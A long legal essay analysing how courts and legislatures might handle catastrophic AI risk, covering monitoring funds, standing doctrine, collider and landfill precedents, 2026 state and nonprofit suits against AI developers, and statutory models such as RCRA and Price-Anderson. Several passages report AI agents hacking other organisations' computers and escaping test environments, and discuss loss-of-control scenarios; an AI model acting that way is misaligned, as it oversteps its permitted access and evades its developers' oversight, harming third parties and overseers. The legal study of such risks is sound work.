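Cost is the smallest obstacle. In METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), the organisation sought about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026, including an assessment of the risk of losing control of AI across the industry. The company would also have to pay for computing power and staff time, but the total could well be less than the $50 million assumed in earlier examples. Using the earlier figure of $500 million in added expected loss, a $5 million programme is worth its cost if it removes at least 1 percent of that loss. But nobody has measured how much assessors reduce the risk, and a defendant could fairly demand evidence that they reduce it at all.

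### Who holds the money

Whatever a court made a developer pay for, it would probably put the money in a court-administered fund, as *Redland* preferred, rather than give it to the plaintiffs. New Jersey's high court recommended such funds in *Ayers*, although it left the jury's lump sum in place because the trial was already over.

Early drafts of the Restatement rule called a fund the preferred approach. Schwartz and Appel report that shortly before the 2023 meeting, the Reporters changed the comment to require one except in "exceptional circumstances". One reason to require a fund is that some people who received lump sums did not spend them on tests, and critics have suggested that a healthy plaintiff is more likely to spend the money on something else, such as a car. A fund also corrects for wrong forecasts of how many people will be examined, because if only half of those entitled to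 an examination have one, the defendant pays for only half.

Monitoring funds can operate for many years. Neighbours of the Fernald uranium plant in Ohio sued over contamination, and the federal government settled in 1989 for $78 million. Part of the money paid for regular medical examinations of more than 9,000 people until 2008.

A fund for AI would hire assessors or pay laboratories to sequence sewage, rather than reimburse patients' bills, and it would do so for the benefit of people who never took part in the case. The closest precedent is from Three Mile Island, the nuclear plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down on 28 March 1979. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Three Mile Island Accident*, the small releases of radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

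Residents and businesses sued over their losses, and the case settled in February 1981. *Legal History of Three Mile Island*, by Three Mile Island Alert, a local group that campaigns against the plant, lists $20 million for more than 15,000 claims from people and businesses within 25 miles and $5 million for a Three Mile Island Public Health Fund. *Three Mile Island Litigation*, by Berger Montague, the law firm that led the case, gives the same $25 million total. The insurance pools that covered the plant paid the settlement. The health fund would be worth about $18 million in today's prices.

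The fund commissioned a Columbia University study of cancer among the roughly 160,000 people who lived within ten miles of the plant. The study, published in 1990, found no convincing evidence that the radiation had affected their risk. The fund also financed the epidemiologist Alice Stewart's reanalysis of the health records of American nuclear weapons workers, which had little to do with the plant's neighbours. A federal judge oversaw the fund. Three Mile Island Alert's *A Chronology of Health Problems Related to Three Mile Island* reports that the group and local politicians petitioned the court to remove the administrators, alleging nepotism and poor communication, and failed. Legal bills came to $2.5 million, half as much as the health fund received.

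Pennsylvania's health department did the kind of monitoring that a plaintiff might seek. It kept a registry of more than 30,000 people who had lived within five miles of Three Mile Island, followed them for 18 years, and ended the registry in 1997 without finding unusual health trends, according to the American Nuclear Society's *No Radiological Health Effects at TMI*. About 1,990 people who claimed that the accident had made them ill lost in court, and their lawyers gave up in 2002, according to the Associated Press' *For Three Mile Island plaintiffs, legal action is over, lawyers say*.

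For a plaintiff suing over AI risk, the fund is a useful model of how to spend one sum on behalf of a whole region. It is weak legal authority because the parties agreed to it, so no judge had to decide whether people at risk were entitled to it. The fund also studied the consequences of an accident that was over. The regulator introduced the measures that made another meltdown less likely, such as better operator training and stricter inspections.

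### Paying to detect, paying to prepare, and ordering a change

A court could order an AI developer to do three things, but judges have granted only one of them as a remedy in risk-exposure cases.

The familiar remedy is payment for medical examinations to detect harm, which the children on the Lockheed plane and the residents of Jackson Township received. In *Price*, the Atlantic City landfill case, the government instead sought an order for a study of the source of the danger, but did not get it.

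The second is to pay for preparedness, meaning measures that would reduce the harm if the event happened, such as spare generators for hospitals, stocks of protective masks, or factories ready to make a new vaccine. The flood protection that Saúl Luciano Lliuya sought in Germany was a measure of this kind, but he lost. In the United States, the nearest example is a 1992 settlement over a Pfizer subsidiary's artificial heart valves, some of which had fractured and killed patients. Pfizer set aside $75 million for research into finding valves that were about to fail and for surgery to replace them. No court appears to have ordered a defendant to pay for preparedness in a contested risk-exposure case. Geistfeld's avoidable-consequences argument would, however, cover a precaution that a plaintiff had reasonably bought for herself. Masks for her household might qualify, if she could prove the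 rest of her claim.

The third remedy is an order that the company stop or change what it is doing. Risk-exposure torts have never provided this, and people who want it seek an injunction instead. The difference between ordering payment and ordering conduct matters for embedded assessors. A fund could pay their salaries, but if the company refused to admit them, a judge would have to order it to change its conduct by opening its systems.

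Each route to catastrophe would need a different court order. A remedy comes closest for a cyberattack through planted code. Paying for detection may be enough there, because whoever finds the code can delete it, and accepted practice already calls for the search. For an engineered pandemic, a warning helps much more if masks and vaccine factories are ready, so plaintiffs would need orders for both detection and preparedness. Courts have ordered detection only for people's own bodies, and they have not ordered preparedness at all. For loss of control, no one can prepare for a system that nobody can stop, and an assessor's warning helps only if the company then halts or retrains the model. A plaintiff would need an order requiring the company to do so, and an agreed standard for when a finding is bad enough to justify that order, which evaluators have not yet written.

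## Suits already brought to stop a feared catastrophe

Several people and groups have sued to prevent catastrophes they feared, relying on laws other than the risk-exposure torts. The suit most similar to one over human extinction concerned a particle collider.

### The collider and the end of the Earth

In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt work on the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border in which beams of protons collide. Wagner had worked as a radiation safety officer and had already sued unsuccessfully over a smaller collider on Long Island. Both men feared that the collisions would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, or strangelets, hypothetical particles that might turn ordinary matter into more strangelets.

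The plaintiffs in *Sancho v. US Department of Energy* relied mainly on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions, and did not plead a tort. The United States had helped pay for the Large Hadron Collider without making such a study.

Physicists had two answers to the black hole theory. The first was that any black hole so small would evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted in the 1970s, though nobody had observed this. CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, gave the second in a June 2008 safety report. It said that cosmic rays have struck the Earth for billions of years with more energy than the collider can produce, and the Earth has survived. The plaintiffs objected that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly through the planet, while one made by two beams colliding head-on might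 be slow enough for gravity to trap. CERN's physicists replied that some stars are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes, and those stars have survived too.

Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the suit in September 2008 without ruling on the merits. She held that the American contribution of $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, was too small to make the collider a major federal action. The collider had been running at high energy for almost five months when the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected Wagner's appeal in August 2010. The judges held that he lacked standing because he had alleged only "potential adverse consequences", and a speculative fear is not an injury. They added that even if the collider destroyed the Earth, the missing environmental study would not be the cause, since CERN had built the collider and the US government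 had no control over it.

The second reason would not help an AI developer, because a developer controls what it builds. The first might well help, although the judges did not explain how much evidence Wagner would have needed to show a credible threat.

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson considered how a judge should have handled the evidence. A judge could not check the physics, and almost every physicist qualified to testify had a professional interest in the collider. Cost-benefit analysis did not work either, because any probability above zero, multiplied by the loss of everything, outweighs the benefit of any experiment. Johnson proposed that the judge assess the reliability of the safety argument from the outside, by asking how settled the theory is, how likely the calculations are to contain mistakes, whether the scientists have been too ready to believe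 reassuring results, and who stands to gain. He noted that the safety argument had changed over time. Physicists first thought the collider could not make black holes. When new theories suggested it might make one every second, they argued that the black holes would evaporate, and later that the survival of stars showed the collider was safe.

Johnson's method suits AI companies at least as well as it suited CERN. A judge who cannot follow the details of machine learning can still see that METR found gaps in the reasoning of one of Anthropic's risk reports. Bias is harder to assess. CERN's physicists denied any danger and had reason to hope they were right, whereas some heads of AI companies have put the danger from their own industry's work at 10 percent or more. Such estimates seem to go against their interest, but talk of world-changing power also attracts investors.

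In February 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to take up a similar complaint from a German woman living in Zurich, who wanted her government to act against the collider. The judges held that she had to explain coherently how the harm could come about, even though she feared the destruction of the Earth, because otherwise anyone could block any research by predicting a large enough disaster. A plaintiff suing over frontier AI could offer more than she did, because many researchers in the field share the fear and can describe routes to the harm, though they disagree about how likely those routes are.

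### Standing when the harm is still to come

The US Supreme Court has tightened the federal rule since Wagner lost. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. Five of the nine justices held that a future injury must be "certainly impending". They counted five uncertain steps between the law and the interception of the challengers' own calls, and several of those steps depended on what officials and judges would decide. Some challengers had spent money to avoid surveillance, for example by flying abroad to talk in person. The majority answered that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that is not certainly impending.

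In a footnote, the majority conceded that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead, and the Court has since treated the two as alternatives. *Clapper* is still a serious obstacle for a plaintiff who fears an engineered pandemic, because the harm would occur only if a stranger decided to make a pathogen, got useful help from the defendant's model, succeeded in the laboratory and released the pathogen, and it then reached the plaintiff.

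In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court treated suits for money differently from suits for a court order to prevent harm. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals, and had sent the reports of 1,853 of them to businesses. The other 6,332 argued that there had been a serious risk of their reports being sent out too, but the Court held that they could not claim damages. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared them to a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely, which is ordinarily "cause for celebration, not a lawsuit". He added that a person at risk may still ask for an order to prevent the harm if the risk is imminent and substantial enough.

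It makes sense to treat requests for a court order differently from claims for damages, because an order can still prevent the harm, while damages would pay for something that may never happen. This distinction rules out most enhanced-risk claims for damages in federal court. A plaintiff seeking the cost of tests would have to persuade the judge that the cost is a separate injury, as Kenneth Starr reasoned in the case about the Saigon orphans.

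A past incident does not establish standing for a court order either. *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983) involved a motorist, Adolph Lyons, whom police officers had choked until he lost consciousness. The Court let him seek damages but not an order against chokeholds, because he could not show that officers were likely to choke him again. Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents hacked, would face the same objection if it asked a federal court to restrain future models.

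The probability need not be high, however. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. let the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenge a rule on a chemical that damages the ozone layer. The added lifetime risk of skin cancer was about 1 in 200,000 per person, but the group had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them would probably fall ill. An AI safety group could not use this arithmetic for the risk of extinction. If a model has a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone, the chance that it kills at least one member is also 1 in a million, however many members the group has.

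A danger that everyone shares is less of an obstacle to suing than it used to be. When the chemist Linus Pauling and others sued in 1958 to stop nuclear tests in the Pacific, the courts in Washington ruled against them partly because the fallout threatened them no more than it threatened anyone else. Forty years later, the Supreme Court accepted in *FEC v. Akins* that a concrete injury can support a suit even if many people share it. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), which let a state challenge the federal government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases, the majority wrote that the risk of catastrophe, "though remote, is nevertheless real". But Massachusetts was already losing coastline to the sea, and the Court gave it special consideration because it was a state.

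These rules come from the US Constitution's limits on federal judges, so state courts do not have to follow them. Some states have similar requirements, and Colorado's court of appeals has ruled against a plaintiff who had only an increased risk. Others leave the matter largely to their legislatures. A plaintiff suing over AI risk therefore has good reason to sue in state court under a state statute, and the defendant has good reason to try to move the case to federal court.

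### The landfill above the coal mine

A plaintiff with standing can ask for an order, but whether a judge should grant it depends largely on how likely and how serious the harm is. *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981) is a leading American example.

SCA ran a chemical waste landfill of about 130 acres, most of it inside the village of Wilsonville, Illinois, above an abandoned coal mine. State and federal regulators had approved it. Residents complained of dust and smells, but the disaster they feared had not happened. The village's experts testified that the mine would subside and open channels for chemicals to reach the groundwater, and that the buried chemicals could react and explode. The company's experts called the site safe. After a trial of 104 days, the judge ordered SCA to stop accepting waste and to dig up and remove what it had already buried.

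The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the order. It accepted that a court should stop a future nuisance only if the harm is "highly probable", but found that the village had met that test. Several experts had testified that the chemicals would escape, and the justices saw no reason to wait until they did.

The same court refused in *Berry* to make Chicago pay for blood tests, because an increased risk is not an injury. The decisions are consistent because the village wanted a danger removed, while the Chicago residents wanted money for being exposed to one. Courts in a state that rejects medical monitoring claims may therefore still act to stop a sufficiently probable disaster.

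A suit over AI catastrophe would be weak on probability. Wilsonville's witnesses said that the chemicals would escape, and almost no AI specialist would say with equal confidence that a particular company's next model will kill people. Justice Howard Ryan, who agreed with the result, thought a lower probability should be enough when the harm would be severe. An AI plaintiff would cite him, but his approach leads back to Johnson's problem. Without some minimum probability, it would support an order against almost any activity that somebody thinks could end the world. The German requirement of a coherent account of how the harm would occur is one possible minimum, though a low one.

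A plaintiff who cannot wait for trial must ask for a temporary order. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute over naval sonar's effect on whales, a plaintiff in federal court must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible, before the case is decided. Governments sometimes have an easier task. Florida appeals courts have held that judges should presume irreparable harm when the government seeks an injunction to enforce its police power (its general authority to protect public health and safety).

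### Privacy claims with an apocalyptic preface

The first suit to put AI extinction risk before a court was mostly about personal data. In June 2023 sixteen anonymous plaintiffs brought a class action against OpenAI and Microsoft in federal court in San Francisco, alleging that OpenAI had trained its models on personal information taken from the internet without permission. They relied on privacy, computer fraud and consumer statutes, as well as negligence and other torts. They also warned of the collapse of civilisation and asked the judge to freeze commercial development of OpenAI's products until the company adopted safeguards, including an independent council to approve uses of the products. The plaintiffs dropped the suit in September, by which time another law firm had filed a very similar one in the same court.

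Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the second suit in May 2024. The complaint was about 200 pages long, and he found so much distracting material in it that he could hardly tell whether the legal claims were adequate. He wrote that it contained "policy grievances that are not suitable for resolution by federal courts". He gave the plaintiffs permission to file a shorter version, but the case ended without one.

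The dismissal is weak authority on extinction risk because the judge did not rule on that risk and no legal claim depended on it. The plaintiffs' injury was the alleged taking of their data, and a remedy for that would be to delete the data or pay for it, not to stop the development of more capable models.

### Florida and eight other states

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a state court in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. His office's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts. Four allege violations of the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The other six are for negligence, gross negligence, two kinds of product liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety. The complaint includes no claim for medical monitoring or enhanced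 risk.

Nearly all the harm Florida alleges has already happened. The state blames ChatGPT for suicides, advice to mass shooters, and addiction and cognitive decline in teenagers. Extinction appears in the product liability counts, where the state has to prove that the risks of ChatGPT's design outweigh its benefits. Its lawyers write that OpenAI and Altman know of ChatGPT's potential to cause harm "including—according to them—the extinction of humanity". The next paragraph of the complaint turns to more immediate dangers. A jury could find for Florida without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

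The defendants tried to move the case to federal court. Florida had anticipated this by disclaiming any federal claim, although one count relies on violations of a federal children's privacy law to show that OpenAI's practices are unfair under state law. A federal judge sent the suit back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), so Florida does not have to meet the federal rules on standing.

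On 28 September, Florida moved for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models, which its original complaint had not specifically requested. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, report that the attorney general sought the order on the ground that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology. Stan reports that the order would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, and forbid the company from misrepresenting the chatbot's safety. It would also restrict ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of the first person.

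Florida's lawyers rely on what the company's leaders have said about slowing down. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," they write in the motion. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a chief executive who would welcome a slowdown that binds every developer has not agreed to an order that binds only his company. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, made a similar point when he called for industry-wide policies, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

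Pusateri also said that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had added safeguards. The pause could count against Florida, because a judge may see no need for an urgent order to stop what has already stopped. But courts are wary of defendants who stop voluntarily and remain free to start again. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Supreme Court required a polluter to make it absolutely clear that its violations could not reasonably be expected to recur. OpenAI has promised only to add safeguards before it resumes. That is close to what Florida wants, but OpenAI would decide when the safeguards are good enough.

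A harder problem for Florida is that the order it now wants doesn't closely match the claims it has pleaded. A temporary order is supposed to protect what the plaintiff could win at trial. Proof that ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to harm themselves would support keeping teenagers off ChatGPT, but it would give much less support to stopping the training of a new model that no teenager has used. The incidents in which OpenAI's agents hacked other organisations are better evidence for stopping the training, but most of them came to light after the state filed its complaint.

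In October 2026 eight other states sued OpenAI in courts across the country. Claims Journal reports that the states allege ChatGPT coached users, some of them teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They ask for financial penalties and an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

That order would be difficult to enforce. Courts generally require an injunction to state precisely what the defendant must do or avoid, so that the defendant knows when it is in contempt. No accepted test shows that a model is aligned with human values, and people disagree about those values. The company could not prove its compliance, and the states would have difficulty proving a violation. Florida's demand for independent guardrails is somewhat more workable, because a judge can at least establish whether an outside body has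 reviewed a model.

### The San Francisco suit

Only one of these AI cases is mainly about catastrophe. Four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) filed it in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026 against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Matthew Platkin, a former New Jersey attorney general, represents the nonprofits.

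California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

1. The recursive self-improvement of AI systems, meaning their use to build more capable successors.
2. The development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, that is, systems that match or exceed people across the board.
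3. The deployment of advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks.
4. The deployment of systems that hack other people's computers.
5. The deployment of systems that can escape their developers' control.

According to Hetzscholdt's *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026), the plaintiffs want a court order barring the defendants from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best on the day of filing. The plaintiffs also want to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable AI.

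The statute has advantages that no tort offers. A court may issue an order against anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so plaintiffs can sue over a practice that has not begun. Private plaintiffs can get only an order and the return of money or property, so a judge need not worry that a ruling would entitle eight billion people to damages. An "unlawful" practice can also be one that breaks another law, here apparently the law of public nuisance. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems. Both phrases resemble California's statutory definition of a nuisance.

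Environmental groups had already combined public nuisance and unfair competition claims in Sierra Club v. Exxon Mobil, which challenged the company's production and marketing of plastic. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part, Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of that case go ahead. But the plastic was already on the beaches, while the nonprofits in the AI case are suing over an event that may never happen.

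Since California's voters restricted the statute in 2004, private plaintiffs must themselves have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The four nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from the companies' models. This may be enough. Jenner & Block's *California Supreme Court Opens Door for Nonprofits to Sue for Anticompetitive Practices* (2023) describes a case that the California Medical Association brought against the insurer Aetna, which had allegedly penalised doctors for referring patients outside its network. The state's high court held that an advocacy group can sue if it spent its resources responding to the practice, provided that the spending was separate from the cost of the lawsuit.

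A federal court would probably reach the opposite result. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), a challenge to the rules on an abortion drug, the US Supreme Court held that a group cannot "spend its way into standing" by opposing something it dislikes. *Clapper* had already rejected standing based on spending prompted by fear of future harm. Whether a court considers the nonprofits' evidence may therefore depend on their choice of a California state court.

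The plaintiffs' evidence is stronger for some of the five practices than for others. OpenAI's agents have hacked other organisations and escaped from test environments. Laws against computer intrusion already exist, but they usually punish people who act knowingly, and a developer whose agents escape unnoticed may not have done so. For self-improvement and superintelligence, the plaintiffs rely mainly on forecasts and executives' remarks. Bot Mutiny notes, for example, that they quote Altman's 2015 prediction that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Yet the order they want mainly targets the practices with the weakest evidence. A judge who found that the companies had let agents attack other people's computers could forbid them to test agents without secure containment, but would have little reason to freeze the capability of every future model.

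Hetzscholdt thinks the plaintiffs have shown real safety problems, but he argues that they treat the companies' incomplete understanding of their models as an inability to control them. Engineers do not fully understand every aircraft or drug either, and regulators allow both because others can assess and limit the risks. The comparison helps the companies only up to a point, since aircraft and drugs need a regulator's approval before sale, and frontier models in the United States do not.

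The headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) refers to bioweapons and cyberattacks, not extinction. That emphasis is sensible because a judge is more likely to accept a cyberattack than extinction as a probable harm, and one probable harm is enough. The difficulty for the plaintiffs is that a narrower harm justifies a narrower order. As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims, and Florida's motion was still pending.

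### What the plaintiffs avoided and what they still have to prove

None of these plaintiffs pleaded a risk-exposure tort, so they do not have to prove several elements that a claim under *Redland* would require. Their suits still raise most of the same questions in another form.

| Requirement of a risk-exposure tort | How nuisance and consumer claims avoid it | What the plaintiffs must show instead |
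|---|---|---|
| A particular person's exposure, above what everyone meets | A nuisance affects a right that the public shares | Authority to sue for the public, or a loss of the plaintiff's own |
| A proven hazardous substance | Any unreasonable danger to public health can qualify | Evidence that systems like the defendant's can cause the harm |
| A significant increase in risk | Neither kind of claim sets a threshold | A harm probable enough to justify an order |
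| A medical test that works | The plaintiffs ask for a change in conduct | An order that is specific, enforceable and suited to the wrong proved |

Michael Buckley lost his claim for checkups partly because tens of millions of people might have made similar ones. That objection does not apply to a single order that an attorney general obtains for a whole state. Public nuisance suits can also fund something like monitoring. After ten cities and counties sued, a California judge in 2014 ordered three companies to put $1.15 billion into a fund to inspect homes for lead paint and make them safe. The local governments did not have to prove that the paint had poisoned any particular child. An appeals court upheld the companies' liability in 2017 but limited the fund to homes built before 1951, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. A fund to search computer networks for code that AI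 agents left behind would be a reasonable extension.

Other states have refused to expand public nuisance in this way. In 2021, Oklahoma's high court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its opioid painkillers. It held that nuisance law does not cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product, and warned that a broader rule would make manufacturers liable for almost anything. An AI company in such a state would argue that a chatbot is also a lawful product. That argument would be weaker against a claim about agents that escaped during testing, because the company was not selling them at the time.

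Judges may also decide that the question does not belong in court. In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), 21 young people sued to make the federal government draw up a plan for phasing out fossil fuels. The Ninth Circuit accepted that climate change was already injuring some of them and that government policy contributed to it. But it held, two to one, that no court could supervise such a plan, and told the plaintiffs to take their case to the elected branches. Judge Josephine Staton, dissenting, compared the government's conduct to shutting down the country's only defences while an asteroid approached.

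California's courts have a similar doctrine for the Unfair Competition Law, under which a judge may decline a case that would require deciding complicated economic policy. The doctrine would clearly cover an order that no company may build anything better than its best model of 12 November, because someone would have to measure capability, decide which improvements count, and reopen the question each time a company claimed that a new model was safer than the old one. A ban on testing agents without containment, or an order to admit inspectors, would require much less supervision, so a judge who was worried by the evidence but unsure of her own role could order one of these instead of a freeze.

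## What a legislature would have to change

A statute can override the common law of torts, so a legislature could remove any requirement that defeats a plaintiff suing over AI risk. It could change the injury rule for these claims alone, since few lawmakers would want to abolish the rule for every kind of harm. Laws on chemicals, stolen data, hazardous waste and nuclear power already relax particular requirements, with limits that lawmakers could copy.

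### Exposure without a toxic substance

Vermont's medical monitoring statute lets a person without a present injury sue the owner or operator of a large facility that released a proven toxic substance (Vermont Statutes Online, *Medical Monitoring*). The plaintiff has to show exposure well above the general population's, wrongful conduct, an increased risk of serious disease, and a medical need for examinations that other people do not have. If she wins, the defendant pays her lawyers' fees and finances a court-supervised monitoring programme.

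Three of the statute's definitions rule out an AI claim. Exposure means swallowing, breathing in or absorbing something. The hazard must be a "substance, mixture, or compound". A large facility must belong to an industry such as mining, manufacturing, transport or utilities, and the industry codes the statute uses put software companies under business services.

Vermont's statute is more flexible about proof, because a substance can qualify either by appearing on one of several official lists or through expert testimony linking it to a higher risk of serious latent disease. A legislature could therefore keep the statute's structure and change only what counts as a hazard and as exposure to it. The narrowest version would cover people who depend on a computer system that a developer's AI agent has entered without permission, such as a hospital's patients, and would make the developer pay for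 a search of that system. It would not cover people who fear a model that nobody has built.

Data breach laws already come close to this. Connecticut requires a company that has lost control of people's Social Security numbers to give them two years of free identity theft protection, and Massachusetts requires 18 months of credit monitoring. People don't have to sue or show that a thief has used their numbers. The customers in *Stollenwerk* sued for credit monitoring and lost. A similar rule for AI agents would require the developer to notify everyone whose systems the agent had entered and pay for the searches, without anyone having to bring a tort claim.

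Businesses would object that such a law makes their liability unpredictable. Vermont's governor, Phil Scott, vetoed an earlier medical monitoring bill because of that concern and concern about insurance. In *Medical Monitoring* (2020), Martin LaLonde, a state legislator, replied that Scott should have worried about the uncertainty facing people exposed to toxic chemicals. He argued that a statute was still worth having even though a federal court had just recognized medical monitoring as a remedy under Vermont common law.

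Scott signed a bill in April 2022, over a year after he had blocked a broader one, according to Inside EPA's *Vermont Passes PFAS Medical Monitoring Bill Sought By Health Groups* (2022). In return, companies got a limit on claims, because the statute is now the only way for an uninjured person in Vermont to claim monitoring for exposure to a toxic substance. An AI developer might accept a similar bargain, in which a narrow claim replaces any wider one the courts might create. The statute's scope was still disputed, and a federal court later had to ask the Vermont Supreme Court whether it covers PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, that did not come directly from a facility in the state, and whether it applies to releases before July 2022.

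### A danger that has not reached anyone

To help people whom no hazard has touched, a legislature would have to drop the exposure requirement. Congress did that for waste in 1984, when it amended the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), the main US law on the subject. The U.S. Code's *Citizen suits* section now allows any person to sue anyone who has contributed to the handling, storage or disposal of waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment to health or the environment". The court can order the defendant to stop or to take any other necessary action, but it cannot award damages. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western, Inc* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the danger must still exist, and refused to let the owner of a polluted site recover what it had already spent on cleanup.

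The word "may" makes these cases much easier to prove than an ordinary request for an injunction. According to Infelise's (2024) summary for environmental lawyers, plaintiffs must show a reasonable prospect of a threat of harm "sometime fairly soon". The harm must be serious but need not be immediate. In *Maine People's Alliance v. Mallinckrodt* (2006), a federal appeals court upheld an order making a company pay for an independent study of mercury from its former plant on the Penobscot River. The plaintiffs did not have to prove that the mercury had made anyone ill. That study, like the one the government sought in *Price*, is close to the inspection an AI plaintiff would want.

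An AI version would need little new wording. It could let any person sue a frontier developer whose training, testing or release of a model may present an imminent and substantial endangerment to health. The court could issue orders but not award money. Plaintiffs would not need to have been exposed or injured, and the court would consider the danger to everyone, whereas under *Redland* a court counts only the risk to each plaintiff.

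Developers would reply that somebody will always testify that a model may be dangerous. The waste law limits suits in ways that would help. A citizen must usually give 90 days' notice to the federal agency, the state and the company, and she cannot sue if the government is already pursuing the same danger in court. She also cannot use the provision to stop anyone from siting a waste facility or getting a permit for one.

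A statute covering AI would probably need a further limit, since a judge can examine mercury in a river but not a model that does not exist yet. Vermont relies on official lists, and a legislature could similarly require a finding by a government testing body before anyone may sue over a model, for example that the model gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen. The court would then not have to decide whose estimate of the probability of extinction to trust. But nobody could sue over extinction until the testing body had found something it could measure.

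Congress cannot exempt private plaintiffs from the constitutional rules on standing, but a state could avoid those rules by letting plaintiffs sue in its own courts. Congress could instead rely on the government to act. The next section of the waste law, for example, lets the Environmental Protection Agency sue over the same kind of danger or issue its own orders, with fines of up to $5,000 a day for wilfully disobeying them.

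### Paying for precautions

An order against a company does not reimburse people who have already spent money to protect themselves. Nuclear law covers one such expense. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear reactor operators to carry insurance and caps what they owe after an accident. After Three Mile Island, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. In 1988, Congress extended the Act to precautionary evacuations, in which people leave because of an accident that may never happen (U.S. Department of Energy, 2021).

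The U.S. Code's *Definitions* section lets an operator's liability include the reasonable extra costs of state and local governments under two conditions. An event must pose an imminent danger of injury or damage from radioactive material, and a state or local official with the authority to order an evacuation must reasonably have decided that it was necessary. State law still supplies most of the rules on who recovers, but the operator's insurance covers the awards.

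A precautionary shutdown could play the same role for AI. Suppose officials learn that an AI agent has left code in a power company's control systems and order the company to disconnect part of the grid for three days. The code never runs and nobody dies. Businesses that had to close would probably recover nothing under ordinary tort law, because courts rarely compensate purely financial losses of that kind. A clause modelled on Price-Anderson, together with a right to sue, would make the developer pay them.

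A developer might fear that officials would be too cautious at its expense. The nuclear definition partly addresses this, since it requires a particular event and a reasonable decision, and general anxiety about AI would not qualify. The size of the losses is a harder problem. If officials locked down a large city because someone might have released an engineered pathogen, the losses could run to billions of dollars a week, so lawmakers would also need to cap liability and require insurance. The U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability* section makes financial protection a condition of a reactor's licence, and the industry's combined cover is now about $16 billion. AI developers need no licence, so a statute would have to impose the insurance requirement directly.

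### Near misses and compulsory insurance

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, by Cristian Trout, proposes adapting the whole nuclear liability regime to AI, with special rules for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be liable up to a cap, without proof of carelessness, and nobody else in the supply chain would be liable. Trout argues that a cap would reduce safety little, because a company can't pay more than its wealth allows and setting the cap far above $200 billion would probably not make anyone more careful. The law would define the events in advance, perhaps by the money lost, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat, and the people or infrastructure affected.

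He expects insurers to act partly as regulators, and the nuclear industry has good examples of this. Its liability insurers employ engineers who inspect plants. The industry's own safety body once took warnings that a utility's top executives had ignored to the company's board and the federal regulator, which led to the executives' removal.

For a near miss, though, the proposal would make the developer liable only for the harm that resulted. If escaped agents cost an outside company $2 million in repairs, the developer would owe $2 million, however close the agents had come to something worse. Any larger penalty would have to come from the insurer, which could raise the premium or refuse cover until the developer fixed the problem. Lawmakers could also add a fine, as nuclear regulation does. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost through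 the lid of the reactor vessel. No radiation escaped, but the regulator fined the operator $5.45 million.

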